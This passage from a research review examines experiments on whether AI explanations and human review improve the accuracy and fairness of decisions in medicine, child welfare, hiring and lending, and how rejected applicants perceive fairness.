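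Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a less dramatic result. The correlations in the paper imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches and 0.1 more helpful ones over the twelve cars than people who didn't. Neither difference is statistically significant, so explanations may have had no overall effect on accuracy. Researchers could test the role of responsibility more directly by telling a random half of participants that they will have to justify their decisions.

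### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), a working paper since revised, reports a Harvard Business School experiment that tested explanations in the form of written arguments. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers judged the decisions against those of an independent expert panel.

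The revised paper's main result is that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, and so rejected more entries that the panel would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

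The rationales also helped evaluators advance fewer entries that the panel would have rejected, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy Okoone. The rationales thus replaced some mistaken approvals with mistaken rejections. A bank might accept that trade because a bad loan costs it more than a lost customer, but it would refuse more applicants who deserved a loan.

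Okoone also reports that evaluators agreed with about 75% of the recommendations whether or not they saw a rationale, while the decisions of a group that never saw the recommendations matched 54% of them. Seeing the recommendations therefore raised agreement, whereas the rationales seem to have changed which recommendations people followed much more than how many.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the panel's view is only an opinion. Nobody knows which entries would have succeeded, so a "mistaken" rejection here is one the panel disagreed with. Robbins raised the same difficulty about identifying a good job candidate. Second, the findings have changed between versions. In an earlier abstract, evaluators who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's subjective grounds for rejection agreed with it more, particularly when they saw no rationale. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rationales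 are what stops people from thinking for themselves.

### Clinicians and biased models

Explanations ought to be most useful when a system has a consistent flaw that an expert would recognise. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), with clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They judged two patients without an AI prediction, as a baseline, and six others with a prediction from either a standard model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

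The researchers randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations, which were images highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the prediction was based on. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that for the biased models, the images highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The table shows how accuracy changed from the baseline, in percentage points.

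| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians were 4.4 points more accurate with explained predictions than with no predictions. Summaries of the study usually quote this gain, but explanations account for only about 1.5 points of it. With the biased models, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost. The 95% interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations may have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

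This result is a problem for the verification account. Clinicians know that bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia, so in principle they knew enough to reject the prediction. Perhaps the images made this knowledge hard to use. A highlighted area shows where the model found something, but the clinician has to guess what it found there, and on a chest X-ray the ribs lie over the lungs. A sentence such as "This prediction relies on the patient's bone density" would have been much easier to check. Jabbour said after the study that clinicians need better tools to explain why a model makes a decision in a way they can understand.

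Later medical studies have mostly found small effects as well. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and highlighted images. The last gain wasn't statistically significant, and since the neurosurgeons saw the highlighted images last, practice could account for some of it.

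Language models can explain predictions in words, but these explanations haven't clearly made reviewers more accurate. Digital Health Insights reports on an experiment in which physicians were not significantly more accurate with such explanations than with the prediction alone. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy. That could help when an unsure doctor can ask a colleague, but this benefit wouldn't be measured in a study of individual accuracy.

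The more favourable results need careful interpretation. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explained advice helped people to diagnose strep throat, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have made them more accurate. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* has stronger evidence that people were checking the advice. When ordinary readers and the AI system had both misjudged a radiology report, seeing the explanation for the system's wrong answer moved readers towards the right one. Persuasion can't explain this result, because it would have moved them towards the system's answer.

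### Learning from outcomes

Reviewers might get better at using explanations if they learned which decisions were right. An underwriter who sees both explanations and outcomes could notice, for instance, that the system tends to be wrong when it relies heavily on length of residence. Most experiments give participants no chance to learn this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 studies in the meta-analysis Michelle Vaccaro worked on, in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. Only 10 of the studies gave participants the correct answers during the main task, and participants typically made about 30 decisions in a single session.

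Berger and colleagues first published their analysis in December 2025 and later revised it. Their outcome was synergy, meaning how much better the person and the system did together than the better of the two did alone. It is negative if the pair did worse. Their estimates, in standard deviations, were:

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Advice without explanation | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| Advice with explanation | −0.31 | +0.30 |

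Among the results with explanations, synergy was 0.60 higher when people got feedback (95% interval 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made little difference. The same figures also suggest that explanations reduce synergy by 0.17 when people get no feedback and increase it by 0.32 when they do. If so, explanations and feedback are complements, with an interaction of about 0.5.

The 0.60 figure for this interaction is much less certain than it looks. The researchers used separate models for results with and without explanations, so they never estimated the interaction. A rough calculation from their published intervals puts it between −0.1 and 1.1.

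None of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback, either. Studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks or participants whose skill was closer to the system's. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other study characteristics in the original meta-analysis, but they could not adjust for unrecorded characteristics. Only 24 of the 370 results involved both explanations and feedback.

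One of the studies behind those 24 results gives a reason to doubt that feedback makes explanations useful. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave participants feedback in three tasks and compared advice with and without explanations. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve their joint performance with the system.

A factorial experiment that randomly assigned both explanations and feedback could settle the matter fairly cheaply. It would need about 500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5, or about 2,000 if the interaction is half that size.

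Reviewers also get worse feedback in real decisions than in a laboratory, where participants usually learn the right answer after every case. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. An underwriter could therefore learn from her mistaken approvals but hardly at all from her mistaken refusals.

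## Do explanations help reviewers correct unfair decisions?

Explanations barely change reviewers' average accuracy, but they could still change the gap between groups. Few researchers have compared that gap in reviewed decisions with and without explanations. In some of the largest studies, either none of the reviewers had explanations or all of them did. These studies can't show whether explanations change the effect of review, but they do show how much unfairness reviewers correct and why they often leave it uncorrected.

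### Screening reports of child abuse

The child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decides which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 its staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which rates risk from 1 to 20 using county records such as earlier reports, criminal history and use of public services. Staff see one score for each report, with no explanation, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

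*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool alone and investigated every child who scored 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with corrected data from the county. The corrected figures cover 17,292 reports about Black children and 15,596 about white children, counting a child each time someone reported them.

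| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff therefore left a gap 10.8 points smaller than the tool's. Some of this difference comes from the threshold. By following the tool at a threshold of 15, the county would have investigated about 59% of these children, whereas staff investigated about 47%, and a stricter threshold would have produced a smaller gap. If the county had investigated only the roughly 27% of children whom the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, the gap would have been 11.7 points. That is still well above the 7.1-point gap under staff decisions, so staff did narrow the gap, though probably by less than 10.8 points.

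The last row of the table suggests this happened because staff kept deciding much as they had before. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of them in 2021. Several said they treated the score as one more piece of information rather than as a starting point. They also had information the tool lacked, above all what the caller had alleged. One family with a long history of using public services scored 20, the maximum, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

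Staff also thought that the tool overestimated the risk for families who depended on public services, since therapy that a family pays for privately does not appear in county records. Black families have more contact with these services, so Cheng and colleagues argue that correcting for this reduced the racial gap even when staff weren't thinking about race. If they are right, staff had found a proxy feature without any explanation from the tool, because they knew where the data came from.

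A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily fairer. If Black children in the county were in more danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected. The accuracy data don't show whether the smaller gap is fairer. In the first analysis, the tool was 4.5 points more accurate than staff at predicting later reports and removals from home, but in the corrected one it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think that either the tool or the staff can be called better.

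This study covers two of the four arrangements in the table, "neither" and "review only". It is evidence that review can narrow a gap without explanations, but it can't show what explanations would have added. Staff who already understood the tool's main weakness might have gained little from explanations.

The gap was 0.7 points smaller after the tool was introduced, but the county changed other practices around the same time, so this doesn't establish that the tool changed the staff's own decisions. Rittenhouse (2026) studied the tool's introduction more closely and concludes that it reduced racial disparities in both investigations and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that access to an algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Both studies compare people who have scores with people who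 don't, so they measure the value of advice. Neither varies explanations or human review.

Allegheny may also be an unusually favourable case. Cheng and colleagues point out that most earlier research found the opposite. Judges, for example, departed from risk scores in ways that made racial disparities worse.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a much less encouraging result in an experiment described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant did as many sums as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train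 two kinds of model. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, the researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between the applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 with a fair system and 477 with a generic one. The generic systems strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

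This bias was about as visible as it could be. Participants saw a grade next to each of the applicant's characteristics, so a woman's profile might show two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers also warned participants who had a generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair system, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With a generic system, participants discriminated against women and against Italians. They were no more likely to follow a fair system than a generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

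Gaudeul and colleagues rightly conclude that human oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic system. Professionals who used that system treated women worse than professionals deciding alone did. But they probably treated women better than the system alone would have, because it strongly favoured men and participants followed it only slightly more often than chance. Participants weakened the effect of the fair system's advice in the same way. Review seems to have pulled the results of both systems towards the reviewers' own preferences.

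Before the task, 51% of participants said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, with German and Italian participants each favouring their own nationality. These stated preferences predicted participants' choices about equally well in all three groups, so neither kind of system changed how much people's own biases influenced their choices.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations don't solve any of these problems. A recruiter who sees two minus signs beside "Female" already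 knows that gender counted against the applicant, but if she believes her employer wants the candidate with the best grade, she has no reason to object. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends clear guidelines, training, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and potential biases.

Everyone in the experiment who had advice also had the grades, so both groups with a system belong in the "both" cell, although the experiment is sometimes taken as a test of review by itself. Because nobody reviewed advice without an explanation, the experiment can't show whether explanations made the discrimination better or worse, and it doesn't support either complements or substitutes.

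### Why hiding gender from the model may not help

The fair systems in this experiment used the common approach of removing protected characteristics from the model. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess use a mathematical model in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) to show that this approach can fail when a person makes the final decision. Their decision-maker starts with beliefs about applicants and updates them after seeing the prediction. If she is biased, leaving group membership out of the prediction may not reduce the disparity in her decisions, and may even increase it.

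Suppose, for example, that 80% of applicants with a certain file repay, in both group A and group B, and a bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. The reviewer wrongly believes that people in group A are 20 points more likely to repay than people in group B. A model that ignores group membership predicts an 80% chance for everyone with this file. She can accept that prediction and keep her belief, because if the groups are equally large, 80% is also the average of 90% for group A and 70% for group B. She therefore approves the applicants from group A and refuses those from group B.

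A model that uses group membership would give her 80% specifically for people in group B with this file. If she trusts it, she has to give up her belief and approves both applicants. Here the model that ignores group membership leads to the larger gap, even though it makes the same predictions for both groups.

This may help explain why the fair systems in Italy and Germany left the bias by nationality in place, since their grades contained nothing that contradicted it. It also fits a suggestion in *Better Together?* that a low risk score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. But the argument holds only if reviewers take predictions seriously, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly didn't.

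An explanation that lists only the factors in the model has the same limitation as the prediction. If it shows a weight of zero for gender, the reviewer learns that the software didn't use gender, but not that women with this score repay as often as men. She would need to know that to stop marking women down herself.

### What happens when the explanation mentions gender

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) examines which explanations make people override an AI system. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies. They were shown the system's recommendations and explanations of which words had influenced them. Some explanations pointed to words associated with gender, and others to words that seemed relevant to the occupation.

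*When Should Humans Override AI?* (Gallaga, University of Texas) reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender. These explanations made participants suspect gender bias, but their overrides were no more accurate than those of participants who saw explanations highlighting task-related words.

Overriding decisions indiscriminately can still change the gap between groups. Suppose a system labels 100 women as nurses, and 20 of them are surgeons. Reviewers who suspect bias change 10% of the labels but can't tell which ones are wrong. They correctly relabel 2 of the surgeons and wrongly relabel 8 of the nurses. The number of female surgeons mistaken for nurses falls from 20 to 18, which is an improvement if one counts only stereotyped mistakes, but total mistakes rise from 20 to 26.

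Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations that looked relevant to the task had the opposite effect, leading people to rely on the system in ways that reinforced mistakes matching gender stereotypes. This is the more worrying result because real systems seldom rely on anything as obvious as a pronoun. A developer who removes the gendered words may leave a biased model whose explanations look relevant to the task.

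The 4.5-point figure is a difference between two kinds of explanation within the "both" cell, so it isn't an interaction effect. It does show that the question of whether explanations and review are complements for fairness may be too general, since the direction of the effect can depend on which words the explanation highlights.

### A biased lender, with gender or a proxy for it

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that best fits this question. The researchers asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real and came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added a gender or a university to each profile and trained the models to be biased against women. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly,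 and others with one that used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

Each participant first judged five men and five women. The model always predicted repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so women's approval rate was two-thirds of men's. Some participants saw only the prediction, and others also saw how much each factor had contributed. The researchers hadn't yet mentioned fairness. The effects of adding explanations were:

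| | Bias through gender | Bias through university |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the system's fairness, out of 5 | −0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Women's approval rate | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men's approval rate | −4 points (not significant) | 0 points |
| Women's approval rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

Participants rated the model as much less fair when they could see it using gender, but not when they could see it using universities. In both cases, explanations led them to approve fewer women, so even those who noticed the bias went along with it more.

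Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. People who mentioned universities relied on their own opinions of them when they saw no explanations, but some who saw explanations adopted the model's assessments, writing that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good college. When the model used gender openly, many participants wrote that they had tried to ignore it, but evidently not enough did. One participant reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Explanations also did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased models.

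With only five men and five women per participant, each participant's ratio of approval rates is very noisy, and an average of noisy ratios can mislead. But the effect seems real when checked against the approval rates themselves. If participants approved about 60% of men, as the model did, a 7-point lower approval rate for women would reduce the ratio by about 0.12, close to the reported 0.10.

This experiment covers every combination of explanations and review. Without review, the ratio is 0.67 with or without explanations, because nobody can act on them. Goyal and colleagues report that participants made fairer decisions than the model in every condition, so review helped, but it helped less when participants had explanations. By the economists' definition, explanations and review were substitutes when fairness is measured by equal approval rates, whether the bias was direct or indirect.

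Explanations and human review were complements for accuracy, as they were for the invented lender whose reviewers restored more of group A's applicants. This result calls for caution because the researchers had made gender predict repayment in the data, with 60% of men but only 40% of women repaying on time. Participants therefore became more accurate partly by sharing the model's bias. In a real bank whose records understate how reliably women repay, the same behaviour would look accurate when checked against those records but would turn away good borrowers.

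### Telling reviewers about the bias

After participants had judged ten applicants, Goyal and colleagues told them all that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that this failed the "80% rule", a guideline used in American discrimination law. Some participants whose model used applicants' universities also saw a chart of how strongly each university was associated with men or women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

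In the group with the proxy, participants who had explanations and saw the chart approved 10 points more women than before, and their ratio rose by 0.16. Participants who saw the chart without explanations rated the model as less fair, but their ratio rose by only 0.06, which wasn't significant. The researchers suggest that people need both explanations and the chart, because people who know that the model is biased against women's colleges still don't know how much this affected a particular applicant.

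That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Although only one of the two results is significant, the difference between them is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval for that difference, about −0.02 to 0.22, includes zero, so the information may have worked equally well with and without explanations.

Much of the improvement also only reversed the drop in the ratio that explanations had caused. Participants who had both explanations and full information about the proxy ended up with a ratio only 0.03 higher than participants who had neither, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this evidence, a bank that wants more equal approval rates and already knows about the proxy has little reason to add explanations. It could tell its reviewers about the proxy or, better still, remove the proxy from the model. Goyal and colleagues agree that fixing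 the model would be preferable but note that an organisation that buys access to someone else's model may be unable to change it.

The experiment also lacked a group that judged the second ten applicants without being told anything. Between the two rounds, all participants were asked in a questionnaire whether the system was fair to different genders. That question alone may have made some of them more careful, and practice may have changed others' decisions. Randomly withholding the information from some participants would have separated these effects from the effect of the information.

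The parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, also used a chart to tell participants about bias. Daish and colleagues report that this significantly reduced sex and ethnic bias compared with people deciding alone. But participants made more decisions with the charts, which shrinks the average absolute gap even when nobody's bias changes. The result therefore adds little to the case for disclosure.

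### Bias in later decisions

Reviewers also make decisions without the system, as an underwriter might when the software is down or an unusual case arrives. If they have absorbed the system's bias, it could affect these decisions too. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, tested this with 294 people acting as hiring managers. Each participant chose between two candidates 20 times alone, 20 times with recommendations from an AI assistant, and 20 times alone again. When the candidates were a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others.

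About half of the participants also saw a counterfactual explanation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B." These explanations were false. The assistant chose between men and women by gender alone, so more education would have made no difference. They were hard to recognize as false because the researchers always picked a qualification on which the rejected candidate had scored lower.

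Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and only 8 of the 294 noticed any systematic bias. The assistant always favoured one gender, so agreement with it directly measures how much of its bias carried over into people's decisions. Explanations didn't significantly change how often people agreed. This part of the experiment covers the "review only" and "both" cells, and is evidence for neither complements nor substitutes. But agreement varied from 63% to 75% across the four groups, so explanations could still have a moderate effect in either direction.

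Surprisingly, in the last 20 decisions, people who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender that the assistant had favoured, while people who had seen explanations shifted away from it. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003). Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations may provoke people into resisting the assistant, perhaps because they sense its bias without being able to name it. Kuhl and Bush don't regard this as a success, since participants may only have replaced one bias with another.

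The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The researchers looked only at pairs of candidates with equal total scores, to rule out differences in qualifications, and only 130 participants had such pairs both before and after working with the assistant. Judging by how much the scores varied, about 8% of pairs would have tied, so a typical participant in the analysis contributed only one or two relevant decisions from each period. The four groups also took part in successive runs of the experiment, so they may have differed in ways unrelated to the explanations. Finally, the reversal was unexpected, because the researchers had predicted that people would move towards the assistant's bias.

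An earlier experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023) on bidding in rental housing markets, as described by Goyal and colleagues, found the opposite. Explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, and this continued after they no longer had the system's predictions or explanations. The two experiments used different tasks and explanations, so both results could be right. For now, it seems safer to say only that explanations can affect reviewers' later decisions, without saying in which direction.

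The table of four arrangements does not cover these later decisions, because the reviewer has no automated decision to review. An organisation should still count them. If explanations narrowed the gap in reviewed decisions but widened it in decisions the same staff made alone, a study of only the reviewed decisions would overstate the benefit of explanations.

### Explanations that reviewers would rather not see

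All of these experiments showed participants the explanation automatically. At work, a reviewer may have to click a button to see it, and she may prefer not to. People in Alex Chan's loan experiment avoided reasoning that might make them morally uncomfortable. A reviewer has an obvious reason not to open an explanation that might reveal that race or gender counted against an applicant, especially if she would then feel obliged to reject a recommendation that suits her or her employer.

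Avoidance would weaken explanations in the cases where group fairness depends on them. In one version of the invented lender example, explanations raise the share of wrongly rejected applicants restored in group B from 25% to 40% and narrow the gap in error rates from 4.5 points to 2.4. If reviewers opened only a third of the explanations for group B, because the rest might show something uncomfortable, they would restore 30% of the group's wrongly rejected applicants. The gap would then narrow to 3.8 points, a reduction of 0.7 points instead of 2.1.

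An experiment that lets reviewers choose whether to open explanations would report the smaller figure, while one that displays them automatically would report the larger, so a lender needs to know which of the two its own review screen resembles. Displaying explanations automatically doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on them, since the professionals in Italy and Germany had the gender grades in front of them throughout. Where an explanation makes a biased recommendation more persuasive, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer who never opens it may make fairer decisions than one who does.

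## How do the people judged see the two safeguards?

An explanation can change how fairly an applicant feels she was treated, even if the decision to refuse her stands. Researchers therefore need to compare all four arrangements (neither safeguard, an explanation alone, human review alone, and both) to estimate how the two safeguards interact in their effect on perceived fairness. At least one experiment includes all four, but the paper about it doesn't report the interaction.

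### The refusal of Kim's loan

In that experiment, published in 2023, Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to judge how a fictional bank had treated a customer called Kim, who had applied for a loan online. Everyone read that the bank had refused the loan. The researchers randomly varied four other features of the story:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Explanation | A list of the information the bank had asked for, or the same list plus the weight of each item and the changes that would have led to approval |
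| Oversight | Software alone, or software plus a bank employee who checks the decision if the software's confidence is low |
| Contestability | No appeal, a reassessment by the same process after Kim objects and adds information, or a completely new decision by a different person |
| Stakes | A loan for a house, or one for a holiday |

Participants then rated the information Kim had received, the process, and the overall fairness of the decision-making, all on scales from −3 to 3.

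Explanations strongly raised ratings of informational fairness. They accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings that the other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.22), which for two groups of equal size is a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. Contestability raised ratings of procedural fairness (partial eta squared = 0.14), and the two kinds of appeal had about the same effect.

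Oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The Bayes factor favoured no effect by 7.4 to 1. The 95% interval extends about a quarter of a standard deviation either side of zero, so a small effect is still possible.

On single questions, appeals mainly strengthened the belief that someone could correct a mistake. They also raised ratings of whether Kim had a voice, from −1.84 to −0.81 with a reassessment and −0.65 with a new human decision-maker, but people still thought on average that Kim had no real say. Oversight slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was. In written comments, 39 participants said that software helps to remove human prejudice, while 75 asked for more human involvement than the bank in their version offered.

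### The interaction the study left out

Yurrita and colleagues did not test whether explanations and oversight interact, although they describe their subject as the "individual and combined effects" of explanations, oversight and contestability. Five of their eleven hypotheses concern interactions between features of the story, but none pairs explanations with oversight.

The degrees of freedom confirm that the models of informational and procedural fairness both leave out the interaction of explanations with oversight. A model of 267 people's ratings has 267 degrees of freedom, minus one for each coefficient it estimates. The model of informational fairness has seven coefficients: one for the overall average, one each for explanations, oversight and stakes, two for contestability because it has three versions, and one for the interaction of explanations with stakes. That leaves 260 degrees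 of freedom, as the paper reports. The model of procedural fairness replaces that interaction with four others, which take seven coefficients, for a total of 13. That leaves 254, also as reported. Including explanations × oversight would have lowered these numbers to 259 and 253. Some exploratory models of single questions have fewer degrees of freedom and may contain more terms, but the paper reports no estimate of this interaction from any of them.

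The lack of an average effect of oversight doesn't rule out an interaction with explanations. Suppose oversight raises perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations when people see an explanation, because they can picture an employee checking the reasons. Suppose it lowers perceived fairness by 0.3 when they don't see one, because the employee seems like another stranger whose motives they don't know. The average effect is then zero, but the interaction is 0.6 standard deviations.

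The study would probably have missed even an interaction that large. The formula for a two-way interaction gives a standard error of 4/√267, or 0.24 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level, an interaction would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations, nearly two-thirds of the large effect that explanations had on informational fairness. It would have to be about 0.9 at the stricter threshold the researchers used because they had eleven hypotheses. Detecting an interaction of 0.25 would take about 2,000 people, even at the 5% level.

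The researchers have made their data and code public, so anyone could add the missing term and report the estimate. It would have a wide confidence interval but still be useful in a meta-analysis.

Yurrita and colleagues did test a related interaction, between explanations and the option to appeal to a different person, which is a form of human review. They expected explanations to alter the effect of this option on perceived procedural fairness, but found no sign of it (*p* = 0.85), with a Bayes factor of 13 in favour of no interaction. Appeals seem to have improved people's view of the process about equally with and without an explanation.

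This result is less precise than the Bayes factor suggests. Only about 178 participants read either that Kim had no appeal or that Kim could appeal to a different person, so an estimate based on them would have a margin of error of about ±0.6 standard deviations. Participants also only read that Kim could appeal. Someone who has to write the appeal herself may find that she needs to know the bank's reasons, and might then value having both an explanation and an appeal much more than someone who only reads about them.

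### Adding up the two perceptions

Yurrita and colleagues also used a regression to predict overall fairness from the other two ratings:

overall = b₀ + 0.27 × informational + 0.87 × procedural − 0.09 × informational × procedural.

The procedural rating was by far the stronger predictor. The scales run from −3 to 3, so zero is neutral. If the researchers used the raw ratings, one extra point of informational fairness makes a difference of 0.27 points for someone who is neutral about the process, 0.09 points (0.27 − 0.18) for someone who rates it at +2, and 0.45 points (0.27 + 0.18) for someone who rates it at −2.

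If the negative sign is real, the two perceptions are substitutes. Good information would matter most to people who distrust the process and hardly at all to people who already trust it. But the estimate is uncertain (*p* = 0.07, 95% interval about −0.19 to 0.01), and the limits of the scale could also have produced the negative sign.

Even a well-established negative interaction between the two perceptions would be weak evidence about explanations and human review themselves. The researchers randomly assigned the safeguards but not the perceptions, and a participant who felt sorry for Kim may have given lower ratings throughout. Oversight also had no detectable effect on either perception, so the product of the two perceptions can't be used in place of the product of the two safeguards. The interaction is also small. Starting from neutral ratings, one more point on each perception would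 add 1.05 points to overall fairness, compared with 1.14 if there were no interaction. To learn about the safeguards, researchers would have to regress overall fairness on the safeguards themselves and their product, which they could also do with the public data.

### When a person decides instead of the software

Two larger experiments vary both the explanation and who makes the decision, but they compare software with a person, rather than software alone with software that a person reviews. The interaction between these two factors therefore shows whether explanations improve people's views of a decision more when software makes it or when a person does.

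In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine being rejected for a job as a senior marketing manager after an interview that went badly, with questions that felt too personal. For half of them, an AI system had held the interview and chosen the candidates, and for the other half a human recruiter had. Half of each group got a letter with a reason: the leading candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, as well as experience in senior management and in the industry. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5. The intervals below are calculated from the reported *p*-values.

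| Rating | Effect of explanation, AI decides | Interaction (human minus AI) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | +0.34 | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.10 |
| Fairness of the process | +0.40 | −0.19 | −0.45 to 0.07 |
| Personal treatment | +0.55 | −0.32 | −0.57 to −0.08 |
| Would recommend the company | +0.38 | −0.19 | −0.48 to 0.09 |

Explanations helped less when a human had decided. Two of the four interactions are statistically significant, but the estimates are similar enough that this split probably reflects precision more than any real difference between the ratings. The researchers had predicted that explanations would help more when a human decided, and the data don't support this on any of the four ratings. They still count the prediction as supported for process fairness and recommendations, although both estimates are negative and not statistically significant.

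No group was very happy, with average ratings ranging from 1.49 to 2.32 out of 5. Ratings this close to the bottom of a scale can distort a statistical interaction, but here the distortion would weaken the finding. The scale's lower limit would have raised the average of the worst-rated group, people who got no explanation from the AI, and so made explanations look less useful for the AI than they were.

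*Who Made That Decision and Why?* (2024) is harder to interpret. Each of its 3,068 American participants read one hiring recommendation from either an AI system or a human expert, with either no explanation or one of five kinds: a similar past case, the result of an audit, statistics about demographic groups, the influence of each factor, or the changes that would have altered the recommendation. Without an explanation, participants rated the human as fairer than the AI. The kind of explanation had a statistically significant effect on how fair they thought the AI was (*p* < 0.001), but not on how fair they thought the human was.

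The researchers tested the explanations separately for the AI and for the human and never estimated the interaction, so their results can't show that the two effects differ. The result for the AI also depends heavily on one unpopular explanation, the demographic statistics. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences were that people preferred the audit result and the list of changes to these statistics. None of the explanations was significantly better than giving no explanation, although a separate regression found an advantage for the audit and the list of changes. The findings are compatible with the negative interaction among the Austrian job applicants, but they add little evidence for it.

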